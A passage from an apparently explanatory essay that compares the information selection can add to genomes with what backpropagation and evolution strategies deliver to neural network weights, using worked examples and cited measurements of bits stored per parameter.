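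Watkins calculated how much information selection can maintain against mutation, not how fast selection adds it. He also assumed the most favourable relation between genome and fitness, and said he did not know whether such spread-out codes would evolve. The limit for sexual populations requires a population of more than about 1/(4u), which is 25 million animals at a mutation rate u of 10^-8.

### A bound that includes population size

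Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They compare evolution under selection with what mutation and chance would produce without it. If a result u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without, the information is

D = Σ ψ(u) log2[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

summed over all possible results. For a gene with two equally likely variants, selection that shifts the odds to 90:10 adds 0.53 bits. They apply the measure to the state of the population, the genome of a random member, and the member's traits, and show that

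D(population) ≥ D(genome) ≥ D(traits)

Selection can't shape traits more precisely than it shapes the genomes behind them, so a limit for the population covers all three. Their limit on the gain per generation is

ΔD(population) ≤ k × N × C

The simple bound counts the information in a single choice of parent, but each generation involves thousands of these choices. N is the number of animals, k is the number of parents chosen for each newborn (one for asexual reproduction, two for sexual reproduction), and C is the average number of bits by which selection biases each choice. If only one animal in eight breeds, C is log2 8, or 3 bits.

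C depends on how much fitness varies. Under weak selection it is about 0.72 times the variance of relative fitness, so a standard deviation of 20% gives roughly 0.03 bits. If all animals were equally fit, C would be zero and selection would add no information.

A population approaches the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If one of 1,024 asexual animals carries a new variant and only that animal can breed, the variant takes over at once, and the population gains ten bits at a cost of ten. If the variant instead gives a slight advantage, whether it spreads or disappears depends mostly on random drift, and selection only shifts the odds. This yields little information, but the cost falls much faster than the information gained, so the population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Kimura's and Worden's limits are much stricter because they leave out drift. An appendix to Hledík's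 *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024) covers how drift violates Worden's bound.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated how selection maintains information, using a population of forty animals with 1,000 genes each, all influencing one trait. Selection on each gene was so weak that it contributed only 0.088 bits, but together the genes kept 88 bits in the trait. This took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Without recombination, or under very strong selection, the same number of bits per generation maintained less information. The researchers found no general limit on maintenance.

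Worden would count at most ten bits here instead of 88, because the trait has only 1,001 possible values and ten bits are enough to specify any one of them. Hledík and colleagues get 88 because they measure how improbable the trait's value would be among random genomes, where values so far from the middle are very rare. Both figures are correct. Selection can push a single trait, such as timidity, to an extreme that random genomes would almost never produce, and still specify only one number about the animal.

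### 250,000 generations

Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about 5 million years ago, which is 250,000 generations at 20 years per generation. If selection adds one bit per generation, it has added 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, since then.

For a genome with G = 10^8 sites, MacKay's rate of √G bits per generation comes to 10,000. Over 250,000 generations, that would add up to 2.5 billion bits, or about 312 megabytes. But 10^8 sites of one bit each can hold only 12.5 megabytes. Starting from random sites, the population reaches this limit in about 25,000 generations. After that, selection can only maintain the information or replace it as the environment changes.

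The table applies Hledík and colleagues' bound to their own example of fast evolution, which has 10,000 breeding animals, two selected parents per newborn and a cost of 0.03 bits.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total after 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per generation | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
| MacKay's model, 10^8 sites | about 4,000 on average until full | 12.5 megabytes |
| Upper limit of Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 19 megabytes |

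The larger totals show what favourable conditions would permit, not what happened. MacKay's model assumes that the half of all children with the lowest genetic merit die. He notes that a population smaller than √G becomes inbred and loses the advantage of sex, so 10,000 breeding animals are only just enough for 10^8 sites. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that selection ever sustained 600 bits per generation over a million generations, because some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions undo earlier gains.

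"A few bits per generation" is defensible for three quantities: the growth of a single type that copies itself whole, the gain of a population in which mutation is the only source of variety, and progress on a design whose steps have to come one after another. A sexual gene pool could exceed that rate when many genes are under weak selection at once. For mammals the long-run average could be near one bit or in the hundreds, and the theory does not determine which. The first premise can therefore include the claims that selection is slow and that all the traits of the body share whatever information it adds, but not the claim that human motives had to fit into whatever share of 31 kilobytes was left for them.

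## How backpropagation assigns credit to every parameter

The argument's third premise is that backpropagation computes a correction for every parameter of a network from every training example. This is nearly right, and the corrections take little computation. But a correction for every parameter does not amount to new information for every parameter.

### The chain rule on two weights

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The input is x = 2, and the first weight, w1 = 0.5, multiplies it to give 1. The hidden neuron applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the hidden value is h = 1. The second weight, w2 = 3, multiplies h to give the output y = 3. The target is 5, and the loss is

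L = ½(y − 5)² = 2

Backpropagation works from the loss back towards the input, multiplying rates of change as it goes:

1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − 5 = −2.
2. The output changes with w2 at a rate of h = 1, so the derivative of the loss for w2 is −2 × 1 = −2.
3. The output changes with h at a rate of w2 = 3, so the derivative for h is −2 × 3 = −6.
4. The ReLU has a slope of 1 here, and its input changes with w1 at a rate of x = 2, so the derivative for w1 is −6 × 1 × 2 = −12.

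Subtracting 0.01 times each weight's derivative from that weight gives w1 = 0.62 and w2 = 3.02. The hidden value rises to 1.24, the output to about 3.74, and the loss falls to about 0.79.

The correction to w1 is six times the correction to w2, even though w1 is further from the output. A change in w1 is multiplied by the input, which is 2, and then by w2, which is 3, while a change in w2 is multiplied only by h, which is 1.

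The third step does the hardest part of credit assignment. The training example specifies what the output should be, but not what h should be. Applying the chain rule to the output's error shows that h should go up, and how strongly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the algorithm famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), and wrote that its ability to create useful new features in a network's hidden units distinguished it from earlier, simpler methods. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives by program, traces the idea back to control theory around 1960 and describes several independent rediscoveries.

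### One backward pass instead of one run per weight

A programmer could estimate the same derivatives without calculus by changing each weight slightly and running the network again. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss by 0.1182, to 1.8818. Dividing that change in loss by the 0.01 change in w1 gives a derivative of about −11.8. Each weight needs its own run, so a network with n weights takes n + 1 runs, including one with the original weights for comparison, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation.

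Backpropagation avoids this by reusing intermediate results. The −2 from the first step went into both derivatives. If the hidden neuron had a thousand inputs, each with its own weight, the computer would calculate the −6 once and multiply it by each input, so each additional derivative would take about one multiplication. In a deeper network, the computer similarly calculates each neuron's derivative once, from the derivatives of the neurons it feeds, and reuses it for everything that feeds that neuron.

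The chain rule also works forwards, starting from one weight and following its influence through to the loss. This gives an exact derivative, but the computer has to repeat the process for each weight. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, working backwards yields all the derivatives of a single number, such as a loss, with less than six times the computation needed for the number itself, and typically two or three times. In the survey's timings for a chemistry formula with 50 variables, the backward method took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, the forward method 7.7 times, and testing variables one at a time 28.6 times. The backward method's ratio was about the same with eight variables.

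Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it computes derivatives for both the weights and the inputs of each layer (the second and third steps in the small example). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the same total of six operations per weight per token. A network with a billion weights therefore needs about 6 billion operations to obtain all its derivatives from one token. Testing the weights one at a time would take about 2×10^18 operations, over 300 million times as many.

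The backward pass needs extra memory. The derivative for w2 depends on h, so the computer has to keep h, and every other intermediate value, until the backward pass reaches it.

A smaller complication is that the ReLU has a corner at zero, where it has no single slope. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, found that widely used software got the answer wrong at such corners even in simple cases. They also proved that, under certain restrictions, computing a correct substitute for the slope takes at most six times as much work as computing the function itself. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) likewise finds that this ratio does not grow with the number of dimensions, so backpropagation remains efficient despite the corners.

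### A billion derivatives from three bits

Suppose the small network's weights and input are known but the target, t, is not. The derivative of the loss is 3 − t with respect to both the output and w2, and 6 × (3 − t) with respect to w1. The derivative for w1 is always six times the derivative for w2, and this factor can be calculated before the target is known. If the target is equally likely to be any of eight numbers, learning it yields three bits. Learning both derivatives also yields only three bits, because either one is enough to calculate the target and the other derivative.

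The same holds for a network with one output and a billion weights. The weights and the input fix the proportions between the billion derivatives, and the target determines only their common scale and sign. A language model has many possible outputs, so the proportions also depend on which token came next. But once the weights and the preceding text are known, each possible next token produces only one gradient, so the gradient can't carry more information about the token than the token's identity does.

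This is the data processing inequality again, as with the judge whose thumbs up or down allowed only two gradients.

After the step above has moved the small network's weights, a second pass on the same example gives derivatives of about −7.6 for w1 and −1.6 for w2. These differ from the first pair of derivatives but add no information about the target, which the first pair had already revealed. Further passes likewise help the network fit the example without adding information.

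Backpropagation identifies where in the network the information should go. This raises the resolution of credit, while the data determine the throughput. A programmer who knew that the target was 5 but changed the weights at random would have the same three bits but use them much less effectively. Random changes can be used to estimate the same gradient, but only from many scored trials.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model without changing the model's own weights. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter, with 2.2 million weights, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from the text of the correct answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model produced eight answers to each question,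 and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both methods use backpropagation to adjust every weight in the adapter.

On three-digit addition, supervised training and GRPO both brought the model to roughly 95% accuracy. The supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapters stored about 57. The experimenters also planted secrets that the model could not work out from the question, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. GRPO stored none of it, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so had few rewards to learn from.

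The adapter could hold over 4 million bits at two bits per weight, which is about what Tan and colleagues measured for similar adapters, so capacity was not the constraint. The comparison covers only one model and two artificial tasks. The learning rate was also ten times higher in supervised training, which may explain part of the gap in arithmetic but is less likely to explain the gap in the secrets. The codes whose correct values the model had happened to guess more often became slightly more probable under GRPO, as one would expect if the constraint was a lack of information.

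### How many bits a parameter stores

A trained network can't hold more information about its training data than the data contain, or than its weights can store. A weight usually takes up 16 bits of memory, but training may not be able to use all 16. Researchers measure how many are usable by training networks on made-up data whose information content they know exactly.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 10 million people for their main experiments. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun at random, and stated these facts in English sentences. The choices for one person amount to 47.6 bits, however many sentences express them. After training a network on the sentences, they measured its surprisal on the names and facts, ignoring the rest of the wording, and calculated how many bits the weights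 must contain to predict the names and facts so well. Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about two bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

They reached this level only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, they reached about one bit. For a network of 500 million parameters, 1,000 appearances produce 500 billion derivatives, or about 10 billion for each bit of information to be learned about a person.

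Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a network that has stored nothing about a sequence can't average a surprisal below 704 bits on it. If a trained network's surprisal on a sequence is only 100 bits, its weights must hold the other 604.

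Networks with enough capacity memorised small collections of sequences completely. As the collections grew, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most. They also found that training in 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so almost none of the additional memory was used for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that rounding trained weights to 8 bits lost almost no stored information, while rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

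Newer measurements mostly fall in or near the same range. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with random sequences and got 3.95 bits when they trained a whole network, and less when they trained adapters. Adapters attached to one type of layer stored one and a half times as much as adapters of nearly the same size attached to another. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure for networks that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the estimates in the literature as two to four bits.

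| What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | about 1 |
| Random sequences, 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Random sequences, 32-bit training | 3.8 to 3.95 |
| Random sequences, adapters on a small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Random three-part facts, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Random labels | 0.78 |

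The row on three-part facts comes from *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), in which Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained small networks to memorise random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They report, as their main result, that the number of facts a network can hold grows exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token). This seems to contradict the rest of the table. They attribute the less favourable scaling in earlier work to limited tuning and short training.

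The exponential growth is measured without counting the embedding table, which stores one such list for every entity and relation. In the largest test, the networks memorised 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Picking one entity out of 16,640 takes about 14 bits, so the facts contain roughly 700,000 bits. The network had 4,617 weights outside the embedding table, which could hold only about 148,000 bits even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which made up 99% of all the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get the figure in the table above, which shows signs of levelling off as the sets grow. Their work shows that careful training can make a small network store far more facts than careless training, but it gives no reason to expect much more than a few bits per parameter.

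These figures make the earlier comparison with genomes more realistic. The firm's network in the first example had a billion 16-bit weights, which gave it a nominal capacity of two gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, its usable capacity is 450 megabytes, less than the 750 megabytes of the raw human genome. The 83 megabytes of DNA that stay stable across mammals would fit into a network with about 184 million weights. If the figure holds at that size, which nobody has shown, a network with a trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes, or 600 times the whole genome. Morris and colleagues measured it on networks of up to 20 million parameters.

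The adult brain also looks larger by this measure. At one bit per synapse, it holds about 28 times as much as the trillion-weight network, rather than six times. But this compares an assumed value for synapses with a measured 3.6 bits per weight.

### Local, averaged and tied to the written loss

The derivatives of −12 and −2 in the small network are exact only at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 3. Based on them, a step size of 0.01 should lower the loss by 0.01 × (12² + 2²) = 1.48, but the loss falls by only 1.21 because the derivatives change during the step. With a step size of 0.1, the output jumps to 10.88 and the loss rises to 17.3.

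A gradient can also be zero while the network is badly wrong. If w1 had started at −0.5, the ReLU would have made the hidden value zero, and the output would have been zero too. Both derivatives would then be zero, so gradient descent would leave the weights unchanged and the output five short of the target. In the standard theory of optimisation, as Gasnikov and colleagues describe it, a method picks a point and learns only the function's value and slope there. A gradient therefore doesn't show whether a very different network would do the job better. Selection has a similar weakness, since populations get stuck on local fitness peaks.

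Developers usually average the gradients over a batch of examples and change each weight once per batch. Suppose the small network gets a second example with the same input of 2 but a target of 1. Its derivatives are +12 and +2, so both averages are zero and the weights don't change, even though the output is wrong by 2 on each example. This is the right response for squared error, because 3 is the best single answer. But the averaged gradient would also be zero if both targets were 3, so it doesn't show that the examples disagreed.

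The third premise is therefore true of what backpropagation can compute, but not quite true of what the weights usually receive. The difference may not matter much in practice. Morris and colleagues trained with batches of 2,048 sequences, and their networks could still memorise individual sequences perfectly over many passes. Basareh and colleagues found a different problem with batches. An unlucky random batch could make the loss jump, and the network then needed many more batches to recover. They avoided this by using every fact in every step.

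Backpropagation computes derivatives only of the loss that somebody wrote down, which is its most important limit for this argument. A language model's loss normally covers every token, including those nobody cares about. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person one fixed biography instead of many rewordings, the networks stored slightly fewer facts because they used some of their capacity to memorise sentence structures.

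Irrelevant text had a much larger effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, so that seven out of every eight training tokens were junk. When the useful facts appeared 100 times each, the networks stored 20 times less of them than networks trained without junk. Even with 1,000 appearances each, they stored 1.3 times less than junk-free networks that had seen the facts 100 times. Backpropagation computed a derivative for every weight on the junk as well as on the facts. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

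## How evolution strategies estimate a gradient from fitness scores

Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that, unlike backpropagation, don't need a differentiable loss or access to every intermediate value in the network. A program creates variants of the network by changing all the weights at random, scores them, and moves the weights towards the variants that scored better. As in natural selection, the scores are the only feedback, but the program combines the scores of all the variants, good and bad, into a correction for each weight.

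### Scoring random changes

One step of the method works as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each weight from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call this list of numbers ε.
2. Add σε to the weights, where σ sets the size of the changes, and record the variant's score, f.
3. Do this n times, always starting from the original weights w.
4. Multiply each list by its score and average the results:

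ĝ = (1/nσ) × Σ f(w + σε) ε

5. Move the original weights a small distance along ĝ and discard the variants.

If the score is a loss, the weights move in the opposite direction. Many versions test each list of random numbers twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them, and use half the difference between the two scores. Taking the difference cancels anything that affects both scores equally, such as an unusually hard set of test questions.

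The small network from earlier, with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 3, has a loss of 2 with derivatives of −12 and −2. If σ is 0.01 and the first direction is (1, 1), adding 0.01 to both weights lowers the loss to about 1.862, and subtracting 0.01 raises it to about 2.142. Half the difference, divided by 0.01, is −14, so this direction gives the estimate (−14, −14). The same calculation for the direction (1, −1) gives −10, so the estimate is (−10, 10).

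Both estimates are poor. The first gives the two weights equal corrections, although one has six times the effect of the other, and the second has the wrong sign for w2. But their errors, (−2, −12) and (2, 12), cancel, so for very small changes the mean of the two estimates is exactly (−12, −2).

Two directions were enough because there were only two weights and the directions were at right angles. A billion weights would need a billion such directions. With random Gaussian directions, the errors in the gradient estimate cancel only on average.

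### The gradient of a blurred score

The estimate averages out to the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. Let J(w) be the average score of all the variants around w. With a single weight,

J(w) = ∫ f(x) p(x − w) dx

where p is a bell curve of width σ. Changing w slides the bell curve along and leaves f alone, so only the slope of the bell curve enters the derivative. That slope is p multiplied by (x − w)/σ², and since x = w + σε, the multiplier is ε/σ. Therefore

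∇J(w) = (1/σ) × E[f(w + σε) ε]

where E means the average over all possible ε. Step 4 of the method estimates this average from n samples. With many weights, the same argument applies to each one.

The formula doesn't use the derivative of f, so the method also works with scores that have no useful slope. Suppose a network passes a test if a certain weight exceeds 1 and fails otherwise. At a weight of 0.9, the derivative of the score is zero. With σ = 0.1, however, about 16% of the variants pass, and the smoothed score increases with the weight at a slope of 2.4. Smoothing also helps the small network when w1 starts at −0.5, where the ReLU outputs zero and both derivatives are zero. With σ = 0.5, about one variant in six has a positive w1. These variants nearly always have a lower loss, so the average correction raises w1.

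Blurring may distort the slope of the score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the estimate's average approaches the true gradient as the network grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. The square root arises because a vector of d random numbers has a length of about √d, so each variant is about σ√d away from the original. If σ shrinks more slowly, the difference between the estimate's average and the true gradient can grow without limit, even for some smooth and well-behaved scores.

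In practice, σ needs careful tuning. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) trained language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights this way. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100%.

### How accurate the estimate is

Suppose the changes are so small that the score is effectively a straight line over their range. One sample then yields the estimate ε(ε·g), where g is the true gradient and ε·g is the slope in the sampled direction. On average this equals g, but a single sample is far longer than g, because it points along ε and has random entries for all d weights. Kaya and Hashemi give the exact mean squared error for n samples:

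E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((d + 1)/n) × ‖g‖²

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The estimate consists of g plus an error that is nearly at right angles to it, so its squared length is about ‖g‖² × (1 + (d + 1)/n). Dividing the length of g by the length of the estimate gives

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/n) ≈ √(n/d)

where the last step holds when n is much smaller than d. For a network with a billion weights, 30 variants give a cosine of about 0.00017 and a million variants give 0.03. A cosine of 0.71 takes a billion variants, and at about the same cost a programmer could test every weight separately and get the gradient almost exactly.

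The formula agrees well with a test on a real network. Kaya and Hashemi perturbed small blocks of 256 weights in a language model and averaged over 8,192 directions. For the kind of noise they used, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.981 to 0.984 between the resulting estimate and the gradient from backpropagation, and they measured 0.980 to 0.984.

Like backpropagation, evolution strategies produce a correction for every weight, but with few variants almost all of each correction is noise. Any information the corrections carry about the task must come from the scores. In Sarkar and colleagues' system, the computers exchange only these scores, because each can regenerate the others' random numbers from known seeds.

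### Why 30 variants can be enough

A gradient estimate with a cosine of only 0.00017 can still be useful, because movement at right angles to the gradient does no harm unless the loss curves upwards in that direction. The harm depends on how many directions are curved.

Suppose that the loss has curvature λ in r directions, including the direction of the gradient, and is flat in all the others. Gradient descent can take steps of up to 2/λ times the gradient before it overshoots so far that the loss rises. The noise in the evolution strategy's estimate spreads evenly over all d directions, but only the part in the r curved directions raises the loss. The largest useful step is therefore

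2 / (λ × (1 + (r + 1)/n))

With 30 variants, the steps must be about 33 million times smaller than those of gradient descent if a billion directions are curved. If only 30 directions are curved, the steps can be about half as large as those of gradient descent, however many weights the network has.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained language model to a new task, may be close to the second case. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting the weights along a small number of directions could be as effective as adjusting every weight independently. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes later work in which updating just 13 parameters taught a model to solve mathematical problems, and other work in which a few directions accounted for most of the gain in reward.

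These findings concern networks that had already learned a great deal. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest populations did much worse on the same data. With the largest population, the model's average surprisal on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by backpropagation. But the two networks had different designs, the one trained by backpropagation used only the simplest form of gradient descent, and the evolution strategy took about 180 times as many hours of computing. The evolution strategy may be useful when data are scarce and computing is plentiful, but this result does not show that it learns more efficiently than backpropagation.

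### From small networks to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in Berlin in the mid-1960s and continued through the 1970s. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits Tim Salimans and colleagues with first applying them to deep networks, in 2017. Their results on video games and simulated robots were comparable to those of reinforcement learning. Also in 2017, Zhang, Clune and Stanley used an evolution strategy to train an image network with about three million weights, and found that a large enough population could approximate the performance of ordinary gradient descent. In 2018 Lehman and colleagues trained networks of nearly 167,000 weights, some with an evolution strategy and others with a method that estimates the gradient at a single point. The networks from the evolution strategy coped better with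 random changes to their weights, as expected, because an evolution strategy optimises the average score across nearby weight settings.

Sarkar and colleagues write that Salimans and colleagues used populations of up to 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues write that the early studies used 10,000 or more. Surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 variants per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, raised it to only 32.5%.

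A later comparison did not reproduce this advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight tests. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, then found that the evolution strategy, provided it ran for 300 steps, scored slightly higher than GRPO on all four of their tasks.

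| Work | Model | Variants per step | Countdown, evolution strategy | Countdown, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 30 | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 30 | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30 | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30 | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 30 | 78.6% | 74.5% |
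| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | up to 1,024 | 35% | 23% |

In the Llama rows, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second. The results seem to disagree because Qiu and colleagues' version of GRPO was weak, even though they had searched for good settings separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues write that the evolution strategy came within three or four percentage points of GRPO on both models, but the gap in their own Countdown result for Llama was 22 points.

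Larger populations require noise that uses fewer computing resources. Changing a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights normally takes 16.8 million random numbers for each variant. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, instead draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. They report that it trains models with billions of weights about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies at large population sizes. According to Kaya and Hashemi, noise of this kind increases the squared error by only 0.098% for a block of that size. They also constructed an artificial score on which the method's average step leads away from the best solution, but this doesn't happen when the score is quadratic.

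With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. They had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory for a model of that size.

Kaya and Hashemi then tested each direction once instead of twice, comparing each variant with the average of all the others. In the same time, about 29 hours, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model received an average of 523 updates instead of 200, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. With the same number of test runs, the two versions scored nearly the same in most comparisons, so the gain came mainly from the extra updates.

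### Drift in directions the task ignores

The noise doesn't disappear after each step. In flat directions nothing pulls the weights back, so they wander at random. Hoy and colleagues derive the average squared distance that they cover:

E‖w_T − w_0‖² ≈ α²Td/n

where T is the number of steps and α sets their size. Their experiment had about 4 billion weights, 30 variants per step and α = 0.00075. For 100 steps the formula predicts a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps, which trained the model on four tasks in turn, the figures were 173.2 and 173.0. In other words, a formula that assumes the scores have no influence at all predicts how far the weights move almost perfectly. The learning takes place in a tiny part of the movement.

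GRPO moved the weights about a hundredth as far as the evolution strategy did, in a nearly perpendicular direction. On the trained tasks, networks with weights partway between the two solutions did about as well as either, which confirms that most of the drift was harmless for those tasks.

It did more harm to some other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks with the evolution strategy, while with GRPO it ended at 78.3%. (On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.) Abdi and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on a test of common sense kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, ending about 10% below its best, while the GRPO model's accuracy stayed stable.

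A step can therefore be correct on average and still change a great deal that the score does not measure, which is a practical drawback of coarse credit assignment. The noise alters the weights behind unrelated abilities, and the score contains no information that the program could use to prevent this. Backpropagation can damage other abilities too, but a weight with no effect on the loss gets a derivative of zero and does not change.

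### Selection as a noisy gradient step

The same mathematics applies to a simple model of natural selection. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers. A parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one copy with a small random mutation m, and one of the two survives to become the next parent. The argument needs three assumptions:

- The fitness function is fixed, so a given genome always has the same fitness.
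- Mutation is symmetric, so mutations of a given size are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are so small that fitness is effectively a straight line over their range.

The mutant's chance of survival rises with its advantage in fitness. For small mutations the chance is about ½ + c(g·m), where g is the gradient of fitness and c is a positive constant. The average step is therefore

E[m × (½ + c(g·m))] = ½E[m] + cE[m(g·m)] = cs²g

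where s² is the variance of the mutations in any one direction. The term with ½ vanishes because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. The remaining term has the same form as the evolution strategy's estimate, and it points along the gradient. In this model, then, selection is a form of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent with random errors in its steps.

This estimate is noisy. If we treat the small network's two weights as genes and define fitness as minus the loss, the gradient is (12, 2). Each mutation moves both genes up or down by 0.01, and c is ¼. A mutant with both genes raised has an advantage of 0.14 and survives 53.5% of the time. Averaged over the four possible mutations, the step is (0.0003, 0.00005), which has the correct ratio of six to one. But in any single generation, each gene either stays the same or moves by 0.01. If the slopes stayed constant,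 the first gene's progress would take about 560 generations to exceed its random wandering and the second gene's about 20,000, whereas backpropagation computes both derivatives in one pass.

Other versions of selection give similar results. One standard search rule always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss. If a mutation raises the loss, the rule accepts it with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the increase. With small mutations, this amounts to gradient descent plus random noise.

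Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, show that, in a certain limit, a class of evolutionary algorithms is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. These algorithms follow a model of adaptation by the biologists John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr, in which mutations are rare and selection is strong, so the population is nearly uniform at any time. The population moves when a helpful mutation spreads to every member, and mutations with a larger advantage are more likely to spread next. Harmful mutations disappear. Under the symmetry assumption, losing them does not change the average direction of movement, because each harmful mutation is the mirror image of a helpful one.

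These equivalences don't show that a method is efficient. If a method treats all directions alike and can only compare scores very close to its current position, the gradient is the only direction it can detect. Almost any such method will follow the gradient on average, including very inefficient ones. The equivalences also cover only the average direction, not the learning rate or the noise. In ordinary gradient descent, the programmer chooses the learning rate, whereas in selection the effective rate depends on the size of the mutations and the strength of selection. The noise in gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples, so it never moves a weight that no example affects, while mutation changes every gene.

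### Where natural populations differ

No natural population meets all the assumptions. The fitness of a trait changes with the climate and often depends on how common the trait is. For example, having daughters is an advantage when most animals in a population are male, but the advantage disappears as females become more common. In such cases, the population's own evolution may keep changing which traits are favoured.

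Mutation is also asymmetric. DNA has four letters instead of a continuous scale, and some letter changes happen more often than others, which biases the average step towards the common ones. Some mutations have large effects, since changing one letter can disable a protein.

Real populations also carry many mutations at once. The two-copy model still applies if each mutation spreads or dies out before the next one appears, but this rarely happens in a large population. Recombination can partly restore the result, because if genes mix freely and every mutation has a tiny effect, each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own average effect on fitness. But neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together for many generations, and a population that splits into two species no longer has a single average genome.

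Even if natural selection were exactly equivalent to gradient descent, it would follow the gradient with respect to genes, and hence to the inherited rules for wiring, learning and reward, not with respect to each synapse.

Selection and gradient descent can both move in the same direction on average, so the argument for more precise control over AI can't rest on the claim that only gradient descent has a direction. The third premise is still right that backpropagation assigns credit with far less computation and far less noise. The size of that advantage depends on both the number of parameters and how many directions matter to the task.

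## What each process can learn in principle

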